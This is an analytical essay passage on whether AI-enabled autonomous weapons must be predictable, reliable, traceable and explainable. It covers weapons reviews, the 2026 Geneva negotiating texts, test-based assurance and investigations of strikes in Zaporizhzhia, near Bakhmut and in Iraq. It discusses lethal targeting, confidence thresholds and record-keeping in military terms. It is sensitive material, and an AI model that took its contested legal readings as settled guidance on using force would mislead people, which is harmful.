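Two of the 20 armoured vehicles stand beside houses with four people in each. On average, one of the ten munitions would hit a vehicle beside a house. Lawyers disagree about whether the "attack" is the launch or each dive. If it is the launch, the commander weighs about ten armoured vehicles against the danger to four people. If it is each dive, nine dives endanger nobody nearby, and she must justify the tenth by the value of a single vehicle. The munitions can't assess each dive this way, because the network does not detect people in houses.

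A simpler precaution would be to draw the weapon's area to exclude the houses. This would put only two of the 20 targets out of reach, and the commander would need to know only that the munitions stay within the boundary.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's expected use, not every possible misuse. States need not publish the results, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough a review was.

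A reviewer of the munition in the valley needs a prediction of its effects. She can also approve it with conditions, such as "open country only, no snow", but to write them she has to know which changes in the surroundings cause errors. Explaining what the network generally responds to would help most here. The engineers have weeks to investigate the network and can test their findings.

Opacity also makes it harder to decide when a state must repeat a review. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS called for a new review after modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Britain preferred "material", which it called more familiar in legal reviews, and the chair adopted the word in his draft of 3 September 2026. A lawyer can read a changed line in a written rule and judge whether the change is material, but retraining a network may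 shift every weight slightly, and only new tests can show whether that matters. If suppliers retrain models overnight, as they did for Ukraine, a review that takes months would also be out of date before it finished.

Not every state accepts the duty to conduct legal reviews. In the Geneva debate, Ukraine said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties have none. It called reviews an emerging standard and said they are especially important for technologies the "capabilities of which are not entirely understandable". Türkiye, which is not a party, said, according to a United Nations transcript, that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations and that nothing in the text requires states to share source code or training data. Other states would therefore have to trust a review without seeing the evidence behind it.

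### What national and NATO policies promise

Several governments have already promised some form of understanding in their policies. The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires a legal review before development and another before fielding. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons, with exemptions for some systems that crews supervise, such as those defending ships against sudden attacks.

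The directive also applies the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. One of them, traceability, requires the relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and to be able to audit its methods and data sources. This covers the system's development but doesn't require anyone to explain an individual label. The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum treats delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, so it is uncertain how strictly officials will apply the principle.

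One of the six principles in NATO's 2021 AI strategy is "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The United States, Britain and Türkiye all belong to NATO. The principle is not law, and it leaves the allies to decide what is appropriate.

Under its principle of appropriate understanding, Britain also asks developers to design systems so that people can understand them. The Ministry of Defence has written that complete transparency about every system is neither desirable nor practicable. It requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Of the three policies, Britain's comes closest to requiring explanations of outputs, because it mentions outputs explicitly.

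All these policies contain the word "appropriate" or something like it. A government can accept such a principle at home because it decides what the word means and can change the policy. In an international text, other states may use the same words to criticise that government's weapons.

### Four words in the UN text

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980 whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The expert group worked from a series of drafts. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* and the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, date the versions, which treated the words "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" very differently:

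| Date | Version | The four words |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | Rolling text | Present |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | Absent |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report | Present, in paragraph 39(c) |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft | Disputed terms still present, with clarifications |
| 4 September 2026 | Final report | Absent, according to Human Rights Watch |

The December text kept its provisions on testing and training, but its omission of agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability drew complaints. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants in an online consultation that January noticed the omission.

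The July draft restored the words, and whether to keep them became one of the main disputes of the final week. The UN's automatic transcript of the 2 September meeting, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), covers the debate on the paragraph, by then numbered 40(c), but is not an official record. Mexico, Spain, Peru and Panama wanted to keep all four words, and Spain called them cornerstones of compliance with IHL. Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense, since anyone responsible for such a weapon would want both.

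Another group of states accepted the words but wanted to qualify them. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan asked to add "adequately" or "sufficiently" before them. Singapore noted that some delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard of predictability the text required. The question is fair, because no weapon is perfectly predictable and a text without a qualifier might seem to require perfect predictability. But adding "adequately" doesn't settle the question, since it sets no minimum.

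Britain said that none of the terms had a distinct legal meaning. It understood "traceable" as the ability to reconstruct a system's data and the logic behind its outputs, not as tracing an attack back to an accountable person. It suggested using only "explainability", since the two terms are so close in meaning. It wanted performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on a system's development and use. That is narrower than explaining every output to every operator, and it would suit the weapons reviewer in the valley example.

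Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, argued that predictability is implicit in IHL, because nobody can take precautions or assess proportionality without foreseeing an attack's effects. It thought the text would work better with the substance of the four words spread across its paragraphs than with the words listed as labels in one. The ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate already covered predictability, and the paragraphs on testing and data covered reliability. Traceability was the least represented, so the university proposed a sentence asking states to keep operational logs. Its representative said this would keep the substance in the text even if the disputed paragraph was removed.

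According to the next day's United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed in IHL, but he kept them and added clarifications because many others valued them. He also made a small change elsewhere in the paragraph. Because an understanding of the weapon is "difficult to ensure", states would now have to ensure only that people can understand it. This is a weaker duty, which a state could meet by providing a good manual even if the crew never read it.

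Human Rights Watch reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed from the final report, along with those to design and development. Removing design and development also matters for opaque models, because engineers can best find out what a network relies on during design. A week later, the chair summarised the adopted report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He mentioned a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, but not predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. This is consistent with Human Rights Watch's account, though a short summary might have left those terms out anyway.

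It is less clear who insisted on the deletion. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not say who objected to which words. Austria said a few delegations had introduced changes "at last minute". Much of the final bargaining took place in informal sessions without public transcripts.

The final text also defines which weapons it covers, and the chair's explanation of that definition affects the munitions in the valley. The text covers a weapon that picks its own targets within a category, such as "armoured vehicles", but apparently not one that attacks a specific group of targets chosen by the attackers, such as a particular formation. Yet the second weapon may use the same opaque network to recognise the formation when it arrives, and could mistake a passing bus for part of it.

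### The positions and their reasons

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats the four words as part of existing law. It argues that paragraph 39(c) and the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects together implement the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. The argument is strong for predictability, since an attacker who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't direct it. It is weaker for explainability, because the summer tests in the valley gave a good prediction without any explanation.

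The ICRC also wants restrictions that don't depend on how a model works. It asked states to restore the provision in earlier drafts that limited targets to military objectives by nature. A tank remains a military objective, but a civilian bus that has carried soldiers may have returned to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

Campaigners value understanding because they see it as part of human control. The British organisation Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It later listed predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and accurate information for the user, among the elements of such control. In March 2026, the international coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) called users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of human control and argued that responsibility depends on that control. In a second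 statement the same day, *Box IV* (2026), it called for a binding instrument that would make these requirements obligations.

Functional understanding means knowing what triggers a weapon, what it does next and when it fails. A crew can learn this without inspecting the model's weights, as drivers learn how a car behaves on ice. This knowledge would have helped the Patriot crews more than a trace of the system's rules. If this is what the campaigners mean, they are asking for less than the word "explainability" suggests, and their position is fairly close to that of states like Britain and Australia.

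The American statement on 3 September was conciliatory. The delegation called its remaining concern a "technical exercise" of stating legal principles accurately and clearly marking anything that is not one. It pointed out that states belong to different treaties. On this view, a list of engineering qualities shouldn't look like a list of legal duties. The United States also argued, in a 2018 working paper for the group, that autonomous functions can reduce civilian harm by making weapons more accurate.

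After the report's adoption, Russia's delegation said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions because IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It said such weapons could significantly reduce harm, and that human control was important but states should decide its specific forms. This approach would leave each government to judge whether its own operators understand a weapon well enough. Türkiye objected to any binding instrument and said the agreed text created no new legal duties.

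The convention's parties decided how to proceed at a review conference that ended early on 21 November 2026. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, more than half. But a majority was not enough because the parties decide by consensus. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". It cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS as saying that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

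The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate, citing a resolution of the UN General Assembly's First Committee in which 163 states had called for an instrument a month earlier. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the path to binding rules was "still open". Nothing in the mandate appears to prevent states from proposing the four words again. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that existing IHL applies to the weapons anyway.

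### The double-standard objection

Human soldiers are opaque too, since nobody can trace a decision to fire through a soldier's brain, and commanders do not ask for that. People's own accounts of their reasons are also unreliable. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. Nobody named its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people is a double standard.

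Soldiers' decisions cannot be fully explained either, which defeats a demand that someone account for everything inside a network. It is a weaker reply to a demand to know what triggers a weapon. Commanders know a great deal about how soldiers fail, because people have long experience of fear, tiredness and revenge. A commander can also tell a soldier that refugees are using the road today, and he will understand what follows from that. A network with fixed weights that takes only sensor data cannot be told this, and a change to an image too small for a soldier to notice can alter the label the network gives it.

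Copies of a network also make the same mistakes. If each of ten soldiers has a 5% chance of mistaking a particular bus for a troop carrier, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten trillion. Ten munitions with the same network, viewing the bus from the same angle, will either all mislabel it or all get it right. Soldiers share briefings and rumours, so their errors are not fully independent, but those errors seldom match so exactly.

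The comparison with a soldier also treats the machine as if it had legal duties. As the GGE on LAWS text states, IHL imposes obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines". The commander holds the duty whether she relies on a soldier or a munition, and either way she must know enough to foresee what will happen. She can question the soldier and check his answers against other evidence, and he, unlike a network, can be held responsible for a wrongful strike. A well-tested network may still make fewer mistakes than a soldier at some tasks.

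### Test results instead of explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should value proven accuracy over explanations, citing cases such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for more than 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. His argument largely holds for weapons under the parts of IHL that need only a prediction, as long as the weapon has done well in thorough tests and is used in the conditions those tests covered.

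Choosing the tests is the hard part. Suppose the 0.05% false-positive rate in the valley example came from 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles, only three of which showed a tractor with a front loader. The network flagged one or two of those three as armoured vehicles, and nobody paid attention. If engineers then find that the network responds to long shapes at the front of a vehicle, they can collect 300 pictures of such tractors and discover that it flags half of them.

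At harvest time, 20 of the 30 civilian vehicles in the valley might be these tractors. The network would flag ten of them along with 19 armoured vehicles, so about a third of its flags would be wrong despite its excellent test score. No team will think of every case like this, though a tester who grew up on a farm might have thought of tractors without any explanation of the network's outputs. A partial understanding of the network can help testers find some cases they would have missed.

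A drug trial also differs from a weapons test because human bodies do not change much from year to year, and patients do not try to make the drug fail, whereas an enemy may try to defeat a network.

### A duty that could favour worse weapons

A strict duty to explain outputs might rule out an accurate network and allow a crude weapon. The munition that attacks anything hot, moving and longer than five metres is easy to explain, but if a fifth of the 30 civilian vehicles in the valley meet that rule, it would flag six of them. Based on its summer figures, the opaque network would flag an average of 0.015. A state limited to explainable weapons would have to choose the one more dangerous to civilians, which seems contrary to the duty to choose weapons that keep civilian harm low.

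However, the disputed paragraph listed explainability alongside predictability and reliability. The hot-object munition would fail the predictability requirement in a valley with buses, even if an engineer could explain it clearly. The objection therefore applies to a rule that requires only explainability, which no state in the recorded debate proposed. The commander is also rarely limited to these two weapons, and could require a person to approve each strike or decide not to attack.

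A duty to explain could make things worse if armed forces met it with poor explanations. A supplier could add a heat map to every label and declare the weapon explainable, even if the maps were unrelated to what the network used. Wood worries that explainability will become a formality, and the word "adequately" would make that easier. Reviewers could avoid much of this by asking for testable evidence, such as which features the network relies on, how engineers confirmed this, and how well the best readable model does on the same task. Rudin's weaker rule already requires the last of these. In the valley, a supplier who had to identify the features its network relied on before approval would probably have found the tractors.

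## Investigating a strike afterwards

Careful testers might have found the misleading tractors before the attack. After a weapon hits the wrong object, an investigator has to work back from the damage to the label, using whatever records people chose to keep.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose a munition with an opaque network destroys a farmer's truck. To find out why, an investigator needs the images the network processed, the exact version of the network, its scores, the settings people entered, and a log of what those people saw and did.

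The network's output, the system's settings and the log can each change an investigator's view of who is to blame. Suppose the network gave a truck a score of 0.84 for "military vehicle", although the commander's order set a minimum of 0.9. The settings show that someone lowered the minimum to 0.8 that morning, and the log shows that a warning about the change appeared on the operator's screen for two seconds. The investigator can ask who lowered the minimum and who designed such a short warning. Without the settings, she would probably have blamed the network alone.

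Investigators need to know which version of the network the weapon used, because suppliers may retrain a network overnight. Engineers can identify a version by its hash, a short code that software computes from the file of weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash. If an armed force stores the weights and the hash before launch, an investigator can later run the same network on the same pictures and compare the scores with the log. Small differences may remain because processors round numbers differently, but they matter only when a score is very close to the limit.

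The pictures are the hardest to replace. The investigator can hide the truck or the dirt track in them and see how the network's score changes, as engineers do when they try to explain a network's output. She has weeks to do this, while the operator had seconds. If the pictures are missing, she can still photograph similar trucks and measure how often the network flags them, but a rate of 3% doesn't show what happened to this one.

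### Which records survive

| Record | Drone that explodes without a radio link | Drone that lands unexploded | Decision-support system on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Usually lost | Survive if the software saved them | Survive if staff keep them |
| Network version | Copy at the launch site survives | Also on board, unless encryption blocks access | Survives if the supplier keeps old versions |
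| Scores | Usually lost | Survive if the software saved them | Survive if the system logs them |
| Settings | Copy at the launch site survives | Also on board | Survive if the system logs them |
| What people saw | Only the launch screen, if anyone recorded it | The same | Survives if the system logs it |

When an attack drone explodes, it is likely to destroy any unprotected record of its model's outputs. The record would be small enough to store on board. If a network finds 20 objects in every frame and the software saves six four-byte numbers for each, ten minutes of video at 30 frames per second produces less than 9 megabytes of scores. Protecting the record would add much more weight. An airliner's flight recorder has an armoured case to survive crashes and weighs roughly 4.5 kg. The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam, carries up to 5 kg of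 explosives, according to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. A recorder that heavy would take up most of the drone's payload, which nobody is likely to give up to help a later inquiry.

Only investigators who can go to the launch site can use the copies there. The side that was struck has little more than the wreckage.

### The Zaporizhzhia filling station

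On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reported that evening that two people had died and nine were wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. A third person died later. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

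The New York Times published the main account in August, drawing on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), explains why they concluded that the drone had chosen its own target. The Molniyas that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted by radio. Inside the drones, investigators found Jetson Orin modules, small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the module was not encrypted, so they could view the terrain pictures the drone used to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of object it would recognise and attack.

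The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but they don't show that software picked the target. A drone that used its camera only to follow terrain pictures to a fixed point, as some Tomahawks do, would look the same from outside and could carry the same computer. In Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?*, the analyst Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. The list of objects in the code seems better proof, since a list of targets has no use in navigation.

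Accounts also differ on where the code came from. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators recovered modules from this attack as well as from intact test drones. The Insider reports that the computers were found in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Meduza notes that the two wrecks officials showed to the reporters were not from the drone that killed the three people. If the code came from another drone, the conclusion about the drone in this attack depends on both having run the same software, which is likely but not certain.

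### How far people directed it

Operators sent the drone to that particular filling station, and most accounts agree that software was to choose the exact object to hit there, probably a propane tank. The accounts disagree about how far this counts as the software making a decision. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, quoted by Interia, called the drone a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a legal scholar, writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that the operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, and so chose a category of target instead of a victim.

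The difference depends on a setting. If an operator entered "propane tank" for this flight, people chose the place and the type of object, and the software chose only which tank. If the drone could attack anything on its list, people chose only the place. The operator's settings would show which was the case, but the Russian unit has them. That unit may be Russia's 50th brigade of unmanned systems. Interfax-Ukraine's *У компанії "Генерал Черешня" заявили про перші успішні ураження російського безпілотника "Молнія"* reports a drone maker's statement that, according to preliminary information, this brigade flies the AI-equipped Molniyas near the city. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone targeted autonomously.

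### What the wreckage could not show

The drone did not reach a tank. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. As far as anyone can tell, the three people died because of a flight error. The network may have labelled everything correctly, or it may not have selected anything by then. Even a perfect explanation of its output would add little to the account of these deaths.

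The list in the code shows what the drone could attack. To know what it selected, investigators would need the last frames and their scores, but the published accounts describe terrain pictures and code instead. That the drone selected the propane tanks is an inference from the list and from the presence of tanks at the station. If the investigators also have the network's weights, they could fly a camera along the same approach, run the network on the pictures and see which objects get high scores. That would strengthen the inference and might reveal what the network responds to, but it wouldn't recover the picture the drone acted on.

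Investigators don't need any of this to ask why anyone attacked a filling station where civilians were refuelling. *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*, published by the little-known outlet Irtafax, reports that Ukrainian authorities opened a war-crimes case that includes intentional murder. A prosecutor could build most of that case on the terrain pictures, which are evidence of where people sent the drone.

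### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a 2024 strike at a Ukrainian embassy press event. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* summarises New Scientist's report of his account. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes, then searched an area by themselves in what he called "Terminator" mode. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and one destroyed truck.

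AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes a drone seller as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." There is also no recording of the attack. His account may well be true, but he has a commercial interest in it, and bodies on an active front line don't show which weapon killed them or what label a network had given them. If one of the dead had been surrendering or already wounded, no record would show it.

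Kokhanovskyy said the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the last stage of an attack had kept the technology from wide use. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose regiment took no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved. Meduza reports that Ukraine has since tested systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, with no reported deaths.

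### A strike in Iraq

A decision-support system, unlike a munition, isn't destroyed in the strike, so its records should be easier to keep. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024) reported that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, had told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms helped to narrow down the targets. One strike hit a parked car in the Iraqi city of Al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian.

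For their joint investigation, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

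The second answer weakens the first, because if nobody recorded which strikes used AI, an investigation would find no indication of it even if staff had used it. The uncertainty is also odd, because the strike was part of the same night's operation. Hehir gives the answer more broadly, as an admission that the department cannot determine whether AI played a part in such strikes. The quoted sentence is narrower, but Airwars adds that none of the hundreds of US civilian harm assessments it has reviewed examined the targeting technology.

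Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied that notice and the model's version into each target's file, the question about al-Rawi would take minutes to answer.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine's design and an operator responsible for its use, because each controls that part. But a learning machine acquires its rules through training and experience, and nobody can read the rules of a neural network, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control to deserve blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

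In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to future weapons with far more autonomy than an image classifier. In his view, the programmers are not at fault if they warned that the weapon might attack the wrong target, and the commander can't fairly be blamed for a choice the weapon made by itself. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

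Most replies hold that the commander does have control. The lawyer Michael Schmitt wrote in 2013 that a person who decides to use an autonomous weapon remains accountable for that decision. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that giving an order can itself be a form of control, which makes the commander responsible for what follows. This fits Zaporizhzhia well, where people picked the station and the day, but it fits less well if a munition that has passed thorough tests hits a bus for a reason nobody could have known.

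Marc Schulzke proposed in 2013 that commanders and developers share responsibility according to what each contributed. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller rejected Sparrow's premise that someone must be to blame for each death. They compared weapons with bridges, which engineers build to an agreed tolerance for failure. When a weapon kills a civilian, they argue, someone is at fault only if the standard set for it was too low or the weapon fell short of that standard, so there may be nobody to blame. The comparison depends on a known failure rate, but a classifier's failure rate changes with the weather and the road.

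Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues on legal grounds that the gap exists. International criminal law requires intent, he says, so a court would be unlikely to convict a commander whose weapon killed people unforeseeably while out of contact. He adds that nobody can verify afterwards what a jammed drone detected, and calls for binding duties on states and liability for the companies that build such systems. The point about intent is strong for an accident. Zaporizhzhia is a weaker example than he suggests, because directing a drone at a civilian filling station is an intentional attack on it, whichever tank the software was searching for. A jammed drone can also store what it recorded, although it will usually destroy the data along with itself.

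### Opacity or missing records

Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* attributes much of the problem to opacity. It argues that people can't properly answer for systems whose workings nobody can explain, and that a legal requirement of explicability would help courts as well as weapons reviewers. In the three cases above, however, missing records did more harm to accountability than opacity did. If the weapons near Bakhmut had used a six-line rule instead of a network, there would still be no video of whom they killed. Central Command's uncertainty about al-Rawi is also unrelated to how a network computes its scores.

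When records exist, they can also be enough to show what went wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the inquiry into the strike on the school in Minab. In 2019, an analyst had noticed that the site had changed and flagged it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Investigators found the note years later and could identify the failure without examining any model.

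Three cases are few, and they may understate the effect of opacity, because an investigator without the pictures never reaches the question of why the network labelled them as it did. Suppose she has every record of the farmer's truck, including the correct settings this time, and finds that the network responded to the dirt track. She still has to decide whether anyone should have known beforehand. The commander relied on a good test report, and the supplier says that nobody could have found the flaw by reading 25 million weights. If no rule required either of them to look for such shortcuts, both may have acted reasonably. That resembles the gap Matthias described, and a better log would not close it. A duty to search for shortcuts before approval would partly close it, because someone would then be at fault for not searching.

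The wording adopted in Geneva in September apparently no longer mentions traceability, so it may not add to the pressure on armed forces to keep logs. Homeland Security Newswire lists the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it among those who might share the blame. Without records of what each did, they can all blame one another.

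Some of the accountability gap would remain even with readable rules and good records. The British inquiry into the lost Tornado had both, but the American inquiry still found that the Patriot crew had not been negligent. A state can owe compensation without any individual being guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, though the United States has not joined it. The US Air Force's chief of staff sent Al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence, but Al-Rawi's brother said they received no payment.
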